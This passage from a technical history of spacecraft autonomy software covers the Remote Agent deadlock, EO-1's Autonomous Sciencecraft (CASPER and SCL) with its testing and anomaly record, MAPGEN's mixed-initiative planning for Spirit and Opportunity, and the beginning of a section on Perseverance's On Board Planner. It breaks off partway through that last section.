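Havelund describes one form of this in *Using Runtime Analysis to Guide Model Checking of Java Programs*. The software runs the program once and, for each variable that several threads use, keeps a list of the locks that every thread so far has held when reading or changing it. These locks let only one thread at a time into part of a program and are different from the executive's property locks. If the list becomes empty, no single lock protects the variable, and the software issues a warning.

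In the published Java model, a thread holds a lock when it raises an event's counter, but the other thread reads the counter without holding one. Runtime analysis flagged this variable. Guided by that warning, and with the counters simplified, Java PathFinder found the deadlock within 15 seconds. The researchers already knew what the error was, so this result is weaker evidence that the method would find an unknown error than the clean-room exercise is.

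Runtime analysis can detect missing protection in a run where nothing goes wrong, whereas the tests that Remote Agent went through could detect a deadlock only if it occurred. Analyzing a single successful run could have provided a warning that thousands of ordinary runs did not, although Havelund cautions that the method can miss errors and raise false alarms.

### Ron Garret's account

In the podcast episode *LISP in Space*, Ron Garret tells Bell how the faulty code came to be written, which neither Bernard and colleagues nor Havelund and colleagues explain. Garret, then known as Erann Gat, created ESL, the language in which programmers wrote the executive's procedures.

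Garret says that he designed ESL so its structure would prevent race conditions and deadlocks, and that the team had a formal proof that it did. The proof assumed that programmers would use only the operations ESL provided. A programmer he had hired to write the spacecraft code could not work out how to express in ESL something the executive needed to do, so he called a lower-level Lisp operation that bypassed ESL's protection. Garret blames himself for never making it clear that this was forbidden.

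This is compatible with the official report. Bernard and colleagues identify what was missing from the code, and Garret explains why ESL, the language meant to supply it, had not. The published flight code gives his explanation some support, because it reads the event counter as `esl::event-count`. In Common Lisp, a double colon gives access to names that a package keeps for internal use. It also works for public names, so this evidence is not conclusive, but it is what one would expect from a programmer who had bypassed the operations ESL was meant to offer.

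Garret's description of a formal proof is harder to reconcile with the other sources. He does not say which analysis he means. If he means the 1997 study, "proof" is too strong a word, because that study checked a simplified model of part of the executive and found five errors in it.

Garret's memory of the recovery also conflicts with accounts written at the time. He recalls that the team sent the executive an event that released it, and that the scenario then continued. According to Bernard and colleagues, the team stopped the experiment. The web page *Very Remote Debugging*, which draws on a 2002 essay by Garret, describes the team as fixing the running code, but the project never sent the patch. Garret also remembers a round-trip signal time of an hour, but it was just over 13 minutes according to the mission log. He admits in the interview that his memory of the details is "fairly fuzzy".

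On these points the earlier accounts are more reliable. But Garret was in a good position to know how his own language was supposed to work, and he has no obvious motive to invent a mistake he takes the blame for. He also gives a plausible account of the diagnosis, in which the team first asked for a list of all running processes and what each was waiting for. One was waiting for something that should already have happened, which made the problem "almost immediately obvious".

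The two accounts imply different remedies. Bernard and colleagues recommend formally verifying the engines, which is expensive, but they note that several missions could share the cost. If Garret is right, verifying ESL would not have been enough, because the faulty code bypassed it. The team would also have needed to check that programmers stayed within the language. A simple automatic search for uses of ESL's internal names could have helped, but someone would still have had to decide whether each use was safe.

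## The Autonomous Sciencecraft on the Earth Observing One satellite

The Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment (ASE), built by JPL and partners, began flying on the Earth Observing One satellite (EO-1) in 2003. Within two years it was the satellite's main planning and control system. Unlike Remote Agent, it could also set new goals in orbit by analysing the satellite's pictures.

NASA launched EO-1 in November 2000 to test new instruments for photographing land. One of them, Hyperion, recorded 220 narrow bands of visible and infrared light. In ordinary operations, scientists picked each scene one to two weeks ahead, and the operations team built the commands by hand. If an image showed an eruption, the data had to reach the ground and be analyzed before anyone could request another. JPL's *Space Technology 6 Technology Validation Report*, the team's own account of the experiment, claims that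 ASE cut this reaction time from several days to several hours.

### From a picture to a new goal

ASE added three kinds of software to the satellite. Image-analysis programs looked for events such as eruptions and floods. A planner called CASPER (Continuous Activity Scheduling Planning Execution and Replanning) scheduled the satellite's activities, and the Spacecraft Command Language (SCL) served as the executive.

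The analysis programs had to be simple. Chien, Sherwood and colleagues (2005) explain in *Using Autonomy Flight Software to Improve Science Return on Earth Observing One* that the onboard processor could handle only 12 of Hyperion's 220 bands. Cloud detection used six of those. Most of the programs compared each pixel's brightness in a few bands with fixed thresholds. The volcano program counted hot pixels and compared the total with that from an earlier image. The flood program did the same with water and land pixels, and the ice program calculated what share of a lake or sea had frozen.

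Depending on the result, the software could discard the picture, send down a summary, or give CASPER a goal to take another picture. An active volcano typically shows up in 5 to 30 of an image's approximately 262,000 pixels, so a summary with only those pixels in the most useful bands reduced the data by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000.

Scientists chose the target, the analysis program and the response for each new goal in advance, and the ground team had to upload the follow-up scene before the analysis ran. The scientists wanted to photograph a target on the next five passes, or until the event was over. According to JPL, this was difficult because the predicted time of a pass two weeks away could be wrong by a couple of seconds, which matters when a picture takes only eight seconds. Extra pictures could also clash with ground contacts that people had already booked.

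ASE could therefore work with the goal "photograph Etna again at the next opportunity" but not with "keep watching Etna until the eruption ends", which is closer to what a volcanologist wants. The first goal is little more than a request for one activity, although CASPER still had to work out everything the activity required.

### How CASPER repaired a plan

Remote Agent's planner started with an incomplete plan and backtracked when it reached a dead end. CASPER started with a plan that might break some rules and corrected it, a method called iterative repair:

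1. Add the new goal to the current plan.
2. List the conflicts, which are the places where the plan violates a constraint.
3. Pick one conflict and change the plan to remove it. CASPER could move, add or delete an activity, break it into more detailed steps, or replace detailed steps with a more abstract activity.
4. Check the plan again, and repeat until no conflicts remain.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the satellite has 100 watts to spare. One activity uses 60 watts from 10:00 to 10:10, and another uses 70 watts from 10:05 to 10:15. Together they need 130 watts between 10:05 and 10:10, so CASPER records a power conflict for those five minutes. It can remove the conflict by moving the second activity to 10:10. If the activity then overlaps a ground contact at 10:15, CASPER has a new conflict to repair. If the second activity is taking a picture of a place that the satellite passes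 only at 10:05, it cannot be moved, and CASPER may have to delete one of the two activities.

This method suits a satellite that constantly receives new requests, because each request changes only part of an existing plan. It doesn't guarantee the best plan, because CASPER changed one thing at a time, guided by heuristics, and could delete a picture that a different series of repairs would have saved.

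Tran, Chien and colleagues (2004) report in *Flight Software Issues in Onboard Automated Planning* that the core of the CASPER planning engine came from a planning system for use on the ground. A week of operations on EO-1 included about 100 observations, which broke down into roughly 7,800 activities. Storing them all in detail would have taken about 224 megabytes of memory, but CASPER had 32. It therefore planned in detail only about six hours ahead, kept later observations in outline, and deleted activities once they were over.

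The processor was also slow, so the team wrote a domain model with only a few resources, which let CASPER produce a plan in tens of minutes. The model left out some difficult calculations, such as when the satellite would pass over each target. People on the ground worked out those times and uploaded them as a table.

### From an eruption on Etna to commands

Chien and colleagues use Mount Etna in Sicily to illustrate the whole process. Combined with the list of activities that JPL gives for its flight tests, the example runs like this:

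1. The ground team sends up a goal to photograph Etna with Hyperion, along with a possible follow-up scene.
2. CASPER adds the supporting activities. The satellite must adjust its reaction wheels (spinning wheels that turn it when their speed changes), turn to the target, take the picture, turn back and adjust the wheels again.
3. SCL expands each activity into commands and issues them to the flight software.
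4. The recorder plays part of the picture back into memory, and the volcano program finds fresh lava.
5. The program sends CASPER a goal to photograph Etna again.
6. CASPER places the second picture at the next pass, adds the same supporting activities and repairs any conflicts over power, storage or ground contacts.
7. SCL carries out the new activities, and the satellite sends down both pictures.

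The team ran this kind of scenario in flight several times. On 14 May 2004, for instance, a night picture of Mount Erebus in Antarctica led to a daytime picture of the same volcano.

JPL removed the complete lists of commands from its report because of export rules, but *Validating the Autonomous EO-1 Science Agent* (Cichy, Chien and colleagues, 2004) includes a short example, the calibration of Hyperion. In CASPER's model, the activity requires the recorder to be in record mode and the instrument's cover to be in a particular position. It has two steps, `yscistart` and `yscistop`, separated by a set time. The matching SCL script checks the same two conditions, runs `yscistart`, waits, and runs `yscistop`.

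A program generated some of SCL's checks, including those in this example, from CASPER's model. This kept the planner and the executive consistent, but it also meant that a mistake in the model could pass into both. The published example shows how this might happen. According to the paper's text and the code comments, the cover must be open, but the code in both the model and the script requires it to be closed. Whichever is correct, comparing the script with the model would not reveal a problem, because they agree.

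### The same limits in four places

The team's main defence against a dangerous command was to enforce each safety limit at several levels. Specialists in each part of the satellite listed the ways in which ASE might cause damage, and the team added every safeguard that took reasonable effort. Cichy and colleagues give two examples:

| Level | Instrument stays on too long and overheats | Instrument points at the Sun |
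|---|---|---|
| Operations team | Look for a switch-off command soon enough after each switch-on | Check where the satellite points while the covers are open |
| CASPER | Plan the switch-on and switch-off as a pair within the time limit | Plan turns only while the covers are closed |
| SCL | Time the instrument and switch it off if necessary | Block turns while the covers are open |
| Flight software | Shut the instrument down | Put the satellite into a safe state |

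For Hyperion, the time limit was 19 minutes.

The flight software's protection was the most independent safeguard because it was older than ASE and applied to every command, regardless of source. ASE also ran on the data recorder's processor instead of the main one, and operators could cut off all its commands at a single point.

SCL was supposed to check the satellite's state before a command, confirm that the command had arrived, and later confirm that it had worked. But the necessary data did not always arrive quickly enough, so the team left out several checks for time-critical commands. JPL acknowledges that SCL then issued those commands much as an ordinary sequence would have.

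### Six simulated years

The team built the model from operations documents, then tested it by giving CASPER old image requests and comparing the resulting commands with those the ground team had sent. If two commands came out in a different order, the model might be missing a constraint. Because EO-1 had been operating for years, the team had a good source of evidence that Remote Agent's builders lacked.

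For formal testing, JPL lists 38 parameters, 22 for the satellite's state and 16 for the goals. With only two values for each, there would be 2³⁸ combinations, or about 270 billion. Like the Remote Agent team, the testers started from a baseline and varied it, an approach that the Perseverance team later departed from. Each test covered seven days of operations. Cichy and colleagues describe three sets:

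- **Baseline tests** used the expected values throughout.
- **Random tests** drew values from a bell curve around the expected one, so that about 95 per cent were normal or slightly abnormal. Other runs favoured extreme values. A picture normally lasted about eight seconds, for example, but an extreme test could set its length to zero or 60.
- **Environmental tests** changed the simulated satellite's state while the plan was under way, sometimes for reasons unrelated to any command.

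An automatic system ran more than six years of simulated operations in the first six months, on workstations and on single-board computers with the flight operating system. Before a new version could fly, it had to complete a simulated year on the workstations, a month on the single-board computers and a week on the flight testbeds, all without a known failure.

The simulator on the workstations and single-board computers checked results against the constraints in CASPER's model, so it could not detect errors in those constraints. The team therefore wrote a separate safety monitor without using either CASPER's or SCL's model. It read only the final commands and checked them against the safety and operating limits.

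Cichy and colleagues write that they could tolerate a missed picture but not a danger to the satellite. The tests therefore gave less assurance that ASE would take every picture it should than that it would keep the satellite safe.

None of these tests could make up for the ground testbeds having no real instruments, transmitter or solid-state recorder. In flight, the instruments received their commands several seconds later than in the simulations. This was a serious delay for a picture that took eight seconds, and the team had to change SCL's model to send the commands earlier.

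### Anomalies in orbit

JPL counts about 25 anomalies up to July 2005, four of which resulted in lost pictures, and describes 14 in detail. *Safe Agents in Space* (Tran, Chien and colleagues, 2005) describes another, from 26 February 2005. The table lists these 15.

| Date | Where it arose | Cause | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 September 2003 | ASE's command interface | Wrong values in part of a command | An instrument rejected a test command |
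| 19 November 2003 | Task priorities on the recorder's processor | ASE and a demanding picture starved a flight software task of processor time | The processor reset during a picture |
| 1 April 2004 | Flight software | A timing bug made a successful step look like a failure | SCL and CASPER cancelled the image analysis |
| 7 April 2004 | Flight software | A message buffer was too small for the extra commands | ASE was down for several days |
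| 14 July 2004 | SCL's model | A rule required a voltage that the transmitter reached only after switching on | Operators had to start the downlink themselves |
| 11 August 2004 | CASPER's model | Two commands were too close together | The recorder stopped before the instruments |
| 15 November 2004 | Ground procedure | Two steps used different memory addresses | CASPER received random values as goals and kept its old plan |
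| 1 December 2004 | Ground procedure | A goal arrived too close to its start time | One lost picture |
| 6 December 2004 | Ground procedure | Planners gave two pictures the same file number | The recorder could not store the second |
| 31 January 2005 | CASPER's model | A rule did not allow for operators switching on the transmitter | CASPER deleted the next ground contact |
| 7 February 2005 | Image analysis | A program wrote over CASPER's memory | The software crashed |
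| 21 February 2005 | CASPER | Repairing an overlap between two pictures left the satellite in an abnormal state | 11 lost pictures |
| 26 February 2005 | Processor load | SCL missed the confirmation that a cover had closed | SCL sent the command again |
| 2 May 2005 | Ground procedure and CASPER's file-reading code | New ground software deleted the goal file while CASPER was reading it | CASPER stopped and ASE missed two contacts |
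| 19 June 2005 | CASPER | Repairing another overlap opened the instrument covers without closing them | CASPER deleted pictures until SCL closed the covers |

Tran and colleagues date the transmitter problem to 15 July 2004, a day later than JPL.

Several faults on EO-1 arose inside the goal layer, whereas both unplanned faults in Remote Agent's flight had arisen outside it. JPL says that modelling errors were the most common type overall, though it puts only five of its 14 detailed cases in that class. It blames many of these errors on wrong assumptions built into the simulators. For example, the impossible condition in the transmitter rule of July 2004 never caused trouble on the ground because the simulated voltage was always at its "on" value.

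That case also shows that an extra check can do harm, since SCL's rule protected nothing and stopped a normal downlink. The pictures survived because a second rule kept SCL from clearing the recorder until the downlink had succeeded. The team fixed the problem by deleting the faulty rule. In January 2005 it deleted another rule, this one from CASPER's model, after judging that the deletion posed no risk to the satellite. An explicit rule was easy to find and remove, but only after it had caused a failure in orbit.

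The loss of 11 pictures in February 2005 is more troubling. CASPER was allowed to resolve a conflict by deleting an activity. An earlier repair had left the satellite in an abnormal state that conflicted with every future picture, so CASPER deleted them one after another. Operators noticed only when the expected pictures did not arrive.

JPL classes this as a modelling error, but the fix was a patch to the scheduling algorithm, so the fault seems to have been at least partly in the engine. A similar failure in June needed another patch. Cichy and colleagues had concentrated their tests on the models because they considered CASPER and SCL mature. Both failures are evidence against relying too heavily on an engine's past record, since a new mission can produce conflicts that earlier users never encountered.

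The layers sometimes worked as the team intended. In June 2005, the plan called for the satellite to turn back towards Earth with its covers open. SCL's script detected this and closed the covers first, which also ended the series of deletions. In April 2004, SCL blocked an analysis program after the previous step had apparently failed. CASPER had already committed to that program and could not withdraw it, but it removed a second one scheduled an hour later. Both responses were safe and correct given the data, but the data were wrong, and the satellite lost an analysis it could have completed.

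### From experiment to daily operations

The team introduced ASE in stages. In March 2003 it tested cloud detection alone, and in July the satellite ran plans that CASPER had made on the ground. In January 2004, ASE planned and took a picture by itself for the first time.

ASE completed its formal validation on 14 May 2004, after demonstrating each of four abilities five times: sending down data, taking a picture, selecting data by their content, and choosing a new target. Failed attempts did not count against it, so the validation did not measure how reliably ASE could do these things. In the data selection tests, the software only simulated deleting cloudy pictures, so that people could check its judgement against the originals.

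A 100-hour run was scheduled for September 2004. According to JPL's summary, EO-1 adopted ASE as its primary operations system in November 2004, but other parts of the report date round-the-clock use to January 2005. The team had not designed the experiment as a primary operations system or put it through the full tests usual for operational software. The satellite had completed its original mission in early 2002, which presumably made the risk easier to accept.

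JPL saw a separate risk that scientists would not accept the software. It paid several science teams to help develop and operate the software, and continued well beyond the required 20 demonstrations.

Engineers also needed to reconstruct what CASPER had done. Its regular telemetry packet, limited to 248 bytes, recorded the conflict, the method and the activity changed for each repair, and any difference between the satellite's actual and predicted states. Engineers could use this record to replay CASPER's choices on the ground if they could recreate its starting conditions. The packet left out the alternatives and the heuristics behind each choice, so engineers could tell what CASPER had changed more easily than why. More detailed logs stayed on board until someone requested them.

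People still chose most of the pictures. Each day, mission planners sent up a file of goals that listed the next day's scenes and ground contacts. By 8 August 2005, ASE had taken more than 2,700 pictures beyond those needed for validation, compared with about 300 further cases of onboard retargeting. The record is therefore stronger evidence for planning from goals written on the ground than for planning from goals generated onboard.

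Automatic planning also helped the ground team. When equipment failures disabled two stations that normally handled more than half of EO-1's passes, the team could produce new schedules within hours. EO-1 stayed in service until 2017, but JPL's figures stop in August 2005.

### How JPL calculated the gains

JPL's best-known figure is a hundredfold increase in science. It comes from dividing the amount of data the satellite collected by the amount ASE sent down:

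| Subject | Collected (MB) | Sent down (MB) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volcanoes | 33,750 | 294 | 115 |
| Ice and snow | 38,100 | 304 | 125 |
| Floods | 25,500 | 239 | 106 |
| Total | 97,350 | 837 | 116 |

This figure measures data reduction. It equals an increase in science per megabyte only if the discarded data had no scientific value and the summaries lost nothing important. It does not mean that scientists made 116 times as many discoveries or received 116 times as many useful pictures. A reduction of this size could still be very valuable for a distant probe with a slow radio link.

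JPL then estimated the gain in dollars. It valued EO-1's ordinary output at $2.4 million a year, based on 8 pictures a day at $1,000 each for 25 days a month. It assumed that ASE multiplied this value by ten, which it called conservative, for a gain of $21.6 million a year. Nobody paid this money, and the estimate assumes that customers would value the additional science at the same rate as the pictures they already bought.

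EO-1's yearly operating cost was to fall from $3.6 million in fiscal year 2005 to $1.6 million in 2006. A JPL report attributes about $1 million of that reduction to ASE, based on an estimate by the mission manager, Dan Mandl. The report dates from around August 2005, before fiscal year 2006 began, so the 2006 figure must have been a budget or a forecast. Even so, the mission plausibly needed fewer staff to write command sequences once operators could send goals instead.

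### Livingstone 2 and later flights

In autumn 2004, the team added Livingstone 2, a successor to Remote Agent's diagnostic program, and it flew until at least August 2005. Chien and colleagues expected it to track several possible explanations of a fault at once, which Remote Agent had not demonstrated. Livingstone 2 used an explicit model of the hardware but had no goals. It could only detect faults, whereas the original Livingstone had also recommended repairs.

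Tran and colleagues note that Livingstone 2 was not running during the four anomalies they describe. It would not have caught errors in the planner or the executive, because its model covered neither. Livingstone 2 was designed to find hardware faults, and none of the 15 published anomalies was a hardware fault.

CASPER was later used on other spacecraft. It was the onboard planner on IPEX, a CubeSat (a small satellite built from standard units) launched in 2013, where requests for pictures and image processing were again explicit goals. Tech Briefs describes a version that also plans from observation requests but uses JPL's core flight software as the executive instead of SCL. These examples support the claim that a planning engine can be reused, at least by the organisation that built it.

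JPL's Dynamic Targeting, which flew on the commercial CubeSat CogniSAT-6 in 2025, responds to its observations much faster. The satellite looks ahead along its path, software checks the view for clouds, and the satellite photographs the ground below only if the view is clear. The first test seems to have needed no explicit goal in the sense used for CASPER. A rule for taking or skipping the next picture is enough, so no planner has to work out supporting activities from a domain model.

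## MAPGEN, the ground planner for Spirit and Opportunity

MAPGEN (Mixed-initiative Activity Plan Generator) helped people on Earth plan each day's activities for Spirit and Opportunity, the two rovers that landed on Mars in January 2004. JPL and NASA's Ames Research Center built it by joining two existing programs, JPL's plan editor APGEN and Ames's planning engine EUROPA. According to a NASA release that SpaceNews carried early in the mission, an earlier version of EUROPA had flown on Deep Space 1 as part of Remote Agent.

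Remote Agent's planner produced a whole plan by itself once given its goals. With MAPGEN, a person decided what to add, move or leave out, while the software enforced the rules and filled in the details. Researchers call this mixed-initiative planning.

### Why the planning stayed on Earth

Scientists had to see a rover's latest data before they could decide what it should do the next sol. In *Planning Applications for Three Mars Missions with Ensemble* (2006), Aghevli, Bachmann and colleagues point out that it is hard to predict how much energy a drive will use or what a freshly dug trench will reveal. The mission could send each rover new commands every sol, and since people had to study the results each day anyway, an onboard planner would probably have saved little time. It would also have needed the rover's computer, which drew so much power that the team used it sparingly.

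The developers could still have built a ground program that turned the day's goals into a finished plan. In *Mixed-Initiative Planning in MAPGEN*, Bresina, Jónsson and colleagues give two reasons for rejecting that approach. First, the person responsible for the plan had to explain and defend it to scientists and engineers at an approval meeting. In early tests, users found that a plan the software had built in one go was too hard to analyse in the time they had. Second, nobody could write down everything that made a plan good, such as which observations could be cut with the least harm, or how hard the plan would be to turn into command sequences.

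Planning entirely by hand was also unattractive because time was short. During the original 90-sol mission, the ground team had 19.5 hours to analyse the rover's data, agree on the next sol's work and prepare the commands. Activity planning was only one of the steps that had to fit into that time.

### From requests to commands

When the scientists picked observations for the next sol, they deliberately requested more than the rover could do. They had only rough estimates of energy and data storage at that stage, and a shorter list might have left some capacity unused. They also gave their requests priorities.

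The team then combined these requests with engineering work, such as testing a heater. An operator called the Tactical Activity Planner loaded everything into MAPGEN and built the plan. If the plan passed the approval meeting, sometimes with small changes, other staff turned it into command sequences.

This last stage was partly manual. Barrett and colleagues report that the team loaded the finished schedule into an Excel spreadsheet and added notes by hand before a program translated it, because some situations needed commands that MAPGEN did not model. Even when a plan obeyed every rule in MAPGEN, the later inspections were therefore still needed to check that the commands were safe.

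### Fixed times in APGEN, flexible times in EUROPA

The mission required the developers to use APGEN for the part of the system that operators saw. APGEN stored each activity at a specific time and simulated the plan's use of power and other resources. It could detect a violation but could not compute a repair, and it could not represent a relation between two activities, such as "take these two measurements within ten minutes of each other".

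EUROPA could. It treated the start and end of each activity as variables and connected them with constraints of the form

a ≤ t₂ − t₁ ≤ b

where t₁ and t₂ are two times and a and b are the shortest and longest gap allowed between them. If a heater must run for exactly 25 minutes, for example, then t₁ is its start, t₂ is its end, and both a and b are 25 minutes. From all these constraints together, EUROPA worked out a permitted range for every time in the plan, as Remote Agent's planner had done. Standard algorithms do this quickly, so MAPGEN could keep enforcing the constraints while the operator edited. APGEN needed fixed times, so MAPGEN displayed one version of this flexible plan and kept the two programs' databases in step.

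The timing constraints came from three sources:

- **The domain model** contained the flight rules and the steps that made up each activity.
- **The scientists** added daily constraints for particular observations, for instance that measurements of how clear the air was should be at least 30 minutes apart. The developers had to write a separate tool for these, the Constraint Editor.
- **The software** made its own choices about order. A flight rule forbids the rover to move its arm while driving, but does not say which should come first. MAPGEN had to pick an order, and then enforced that order like any other constraint.

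Operators could be expected to know the flight rules and the daily constraints, but they were much less likely to know every ordering the software had chosen, which later made its behaviour hard to understand.

### Moving a panorama by 35 minutes

This example has four activities and invented times. The camera's heating must end exactly when the panorama starts. The panorama must finish before a test of the arm begins, so that the arm is not in the picture. The rover may not test its arm while driving, and MAPGEN has scheduled the test before the drive, which must end by 14:30. The operator now drags the panorama from 10:25 to 11:00.

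| Activity | Before | After | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat the camera | 10:00–10:25 | 10:35–11:00 | Heating must end when the panorama starts |
| Take the panorama | 10:25–11:05 | 11:00–11:40 | The operator moved it |
| Test the arm | 11:15–11:45 | 11:40–12:10 | The panorama must finish first |
| Drive | 12:30–13:30 | 12:30–13:30 | No conflict |

The arm test could now start any time from 11:40 to 13:00, as long as the drive was rescheduled when necessary. MAPGEN chose 11:40 because it was closest to the old time, and left the drive's scheduled time unchanged. Bresina and colleagues call this minimising perturbation. The software kept a reference schedule, which recorded where the operator had last placed each activity, and searched for a legal plan that departed from it as little as possible. The reference schedule did not have to be legal, so an operator could sketch a rough arrangement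 and ask MAPGEN to turn it into a legal plan.

During such a move, MAPGEN did not let the operator drag an activity outside its permitted range. Here the panorama can start no later than 12:20, because the panorama (40 minutes), the arm test (30 minutes) and the drive (60 minutes) must all be finished by 14:30.

Dragging the arm test later would also move the drive later, because MAPGEN preserved the order it had chosen. Operators sometimes wanted to reverse that order, so the developers added a "super-move", which suspended MAPGEN's own ordering choices while the operator moved the activity.

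Managing energy required more human judgement. APGEN's simulation plotted the power available over the sol. If the power fell too low, the operator usually deleted or shortened science activities, then moved others earlier to fill the gaps.

### The button that operators rarely pressed

MAPGEN offered three levels of automatic planning. Its menus labeled requests "goals", although scientists had usually already chosen the observation and left only its timing open.

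- **Plan everything** tried to fit in as many of the requests as possible.
- **Plan selected goals** added the requests the operator had picked to the existing plan, together with any supporting activities.
- **Place selected goals** added a single activity as close as possible to a time the operator had chosen.

The search had to return control to the operator quickly, so it did not explore every possibility. MAPGEN limited the search effort for each request according to the request's priority, and left the request out if the search reached that limit. A rejected request might therefore have fitted into the plan.

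Bresina and colleagues report that "plan everything" worked well by its own measure and included nearly as many observations as possible, but that operators rarely used it. Its plans often had no obvious structure, which made them hard to explain at the approval meeting, and they did not reflect preferences that were missing from both the domain model and the priorities. Operators often planned selected requests in small groups instead. The developers had good reason to want people to use their most powerful function, so their report that people avoided it is credible.

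They add that repeated use of the smaller steps led to a similar plan. If so, the quality of the finished plan can't fully explain the operators' choice. Someone who had added the requests group by group had seen what each group displaced and could answer questions about it in the meeting. Working this way also kept a complete plan ready at almost any moment, which mattered with a deadline approaching.

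Operators were happy to leave the timing rules to the software, as long as they could decide what went into the plan and follow how it developed. Ari Jónsson, one of the developers, told NASA that MAPGEN made planning less complex and applied the rules uniformly. The developers do not say how many rule violations it prevented.

### Explaining why an activity would not fit

Bresina and colleagues write that the clearest lesson from watching operators at work was that MAPGEN needed to give better explanations. Operators especially wanted to know why it could not add an activity at a certain time or move one past a certain point.

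In the example above, an operator might ask why the panorama cannot start at 12:45. MAPGEN could return a "nogood", a set of constraints that cannot all be true together. It would contain the lengths and order of the panorama, arm test and drive, along with the 14:30 deadline. The three activities take 130 minutes in total, so the drive would end at 14:55.

One of these constraints is only a choice the software made earlier. If the arm test came after the drive, the panorama could run from 12:45 to 13:25 and the drive from 13:25 to 14:25, and everything would fit. An operator who saw the set of constraints could notice this and use a super-move.

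On the real mission, a nogood could contain hundreds of constraints. MAPGEN did not enforce an activity's constraints until it tried to add that activity, and by then it had already ordered other activities without considering them. Many of these ordering choices concerned small steps inside larger activities, so the nogood had to include those steps too. Operators found nogoods useful when editing the daily constraints, because there were fewer to consider. During planning, only the developers used nogoods, to debug the software.

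The developers then tried to shorten the explanations by replacing the detailed steps of an activity with its total length, and by combining chains of lengths and daily constraints the operator already knew about. In examples from the mission, this typically cut a nogood to a tenth of its length. An explanation with 300 constraints would still have about 30, so they also considered summarising the software's own ordering choices and letting operators expand any part of the summary.

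Even a short nogood answers only one kind of question. David Smith (2012), in *Planning as an Iterative Process*, lists others that scientists might ask about a plan:

- Why is this activity done before that one?
- What would happen if it waited until 4 p.m.?
- Why did the planner leave out this goal?

Smith, a researcher at Ames, argues that the planner can answer some of these questions only by making another plan and comparing the two. A useful answer to the second question might be that the delay would push back three other activities, so the rover could no longer photograph a certain rock in direct sunlight. Scientists can weigh that consequence, whereas a list of conflicting constraints shows them only that a change is impossible. Bresina and colleagues report that users wanted similar help with trade-offs, such as learning what they would have to drop to let the rover drive further.

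### Preferences outside the model

The daily constraints specified what made an observation scientifically useful, but not what would make it better. A scientist could require a spectrometer reading between 10:00 and 15:00, but could not ask for it to be as close to noon as possible, so MAPGEN treated 10:00 and 12:00 as equally good. Scientists could also require three pictures of the atmosphere to be between 30 minutes and six hours apart, but not ask for the widest spacing that would fit.

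Operators could get closer to what the scientists wanted by tightening the limits and trying again, but this took too long for daily use. The reference schedule helped a little because the software tried to keep an activity near the time the operator had given it.

After the deployment, the developers extended the Constraint Editor so that users could enter preferences about times and gaps. They then had to decide how the planner should combine conflicting preferences. For example, one plan might score 9 out of 10 on one scientist's preferences and 3 on another's, while a second plan scores 5 on both. The first plan has the higher total, 12 against 10, but the second is better for the less satisfied scientist, with a score of 5 instead of 3. The developers had methods for finding the best plan by either of these standards, and by others, but the software could not determine which standard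 was fair.

Smith thought that scientists began the day without a clear idea of what was achievable, what their goals should be or how much each was worth. They worked this out by proposing and comparing options, and MAPGEN was used only after they had finished. He wanted a planner that could help during that discussion by offering several quite different plans for scientists to criticise. He called MAPGEN's approach "quite successful" but thought it addressed only a small part of the planning problem.

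Bresina and colleagues give examples of preferences, such as wanting a reading near noon, that were clear enough to write down but that the software had no way to record. Smith's explanation seems to better fit the harder decisions about which observations to drop. Aghevli and colleagues, drawing on a 90-day study of the rovers' operations, also found that people settled these by negotiation. One scientist might give up an observation in return for more of the rover's time on a later sol, and a priority number set before that discussion could not have reflected its result.

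### How much MAPGEN helped

The best-known estimate, from the NASA release, is that MAPGEN increased the rovers' science by 20 to 40 per cent. Kanna Rajan, who led the project, and his team attributed this figure to mission staff. The release doesn't explain how the staff measured science or what they compared it with, so the figure is best treated as the impression of satisfied users, reported by the developers. Development took three years and cost $3.25 million.

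Barrett and colleagues at JPL, who did not help develop MAPGEN, report that planning one sol's activities took up to four hours at first. Five years later, planning as many as three sols often took less than 45 minutes. They credit this improvement to skeleton plans, Excel templates that the rover team filled in before using MAPGEN. These laid out the usual blocks of activity around the communication passes and calculated a rough energy budget, so scientists knew from the start roughly how much they could request. The team could design the templates only after months of learning what a typical sol looked like.

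By then, operators mostly used MAPGEN to inspect a plan that already nearly worked. The constraints had become simpler, and usually just placed the science activities one after another in their assigned periods. This made small changes easy, but moving an observation to a different sol broke many constraints at once and took so long that people rarely asked for it.

MAPGEN still remained part of daily operations, and the rovers' planning tools had produced nearly two thousand plans by 2006. This record shows that the mission could depend on MAPGEN, but we can't tell from it how much the planning engine contributed compared with the operators and the other tools.

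### A planner that waits for a request

MAPGEN always kept its plan consistent, because EUROPA could not calculate the permitted times in a plan that contained a contradiction. But operators sometimes wanted to break a rule temporarily while rearranging activities. They also wanted to freeze part of a plan so that the software would not change it. The developers designed a way to switch individual rules off and on but never had the chance to build it.

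Sometimes the team needed a plan that broke one of the software's rules, because they had waived the rule or because the model contained an error. Aghevli and colleagues also report that users found it disconcerting when activities jumped to new times for no apparent reason, even if the software was correcting a real violation. Keeping each change small evidently did not prevent this confusion.

Members of the MAPGEN team applied these lessons to a new planning tool for the Phoenix lander and the rover Curiosity. Its planning engine, a successor to EUROPA, listed violations and tried to explain them, but generally did not change the plan until the user selected "Fix Violations". It then moved activities or, if that did not work, removed them from the schedule. The display marked every activity the engine had moved, and the user could undo the changes. The new design gave operators the control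 they had wanted, but a plan could contain violations until someone noticed them on the list and dealt with them.

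## The On Board Planner on the Perseverance rover

The plans that people made with MAPGEN reached Spirit and Opportunity as fixed command sequences. Perseverance also ran on fixed sequences after it landed in February 2021. Since 5 October 2023, its On Board Planner has decided when each activity starts, when the heaters run and when the rover sleeps. The planner is the onboard part of JPL's Simple Planner system, which also includes new planning tools on the ground.

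### Time and energy lost to margins

Under the old method, a master sequence woke the rover, started the sequences for each activity at fixed times and shut the rover down again. *In OBP We Trust* (Parjan and Gaines) describes the predictions behind these sequences as highly conservative. Operators could not know exactly how long a drive would take or how cold a motor would be, so they assumed the worst and added a margin to each activity. If the rover finished an activity early, it waited with its computer on until the next start time. This drained the battery because Perseverance uses more power than its generator supplies whenever it is awake, even when idle.

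A 2016 JPL study of the Curiosity rover found that activities used, on average, 28 per cent fewer resources than predicted. A better method could not recover all of the difference, because some margin protects against days that go badly.

Perseverance had less room for such waste because it shares most of its hardware with Curiosity but also had to collect and store rock samples. Moffi, Chien and colleagues (2024) write in *Simple Planner on Mars2020* that the mission had to be more productive per sol than Curiosity's, and that onboard scheduling was part of the solution.

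### What operators send instead

Operators now send a plan file with up to 100 activities. For each one, the file can specify:

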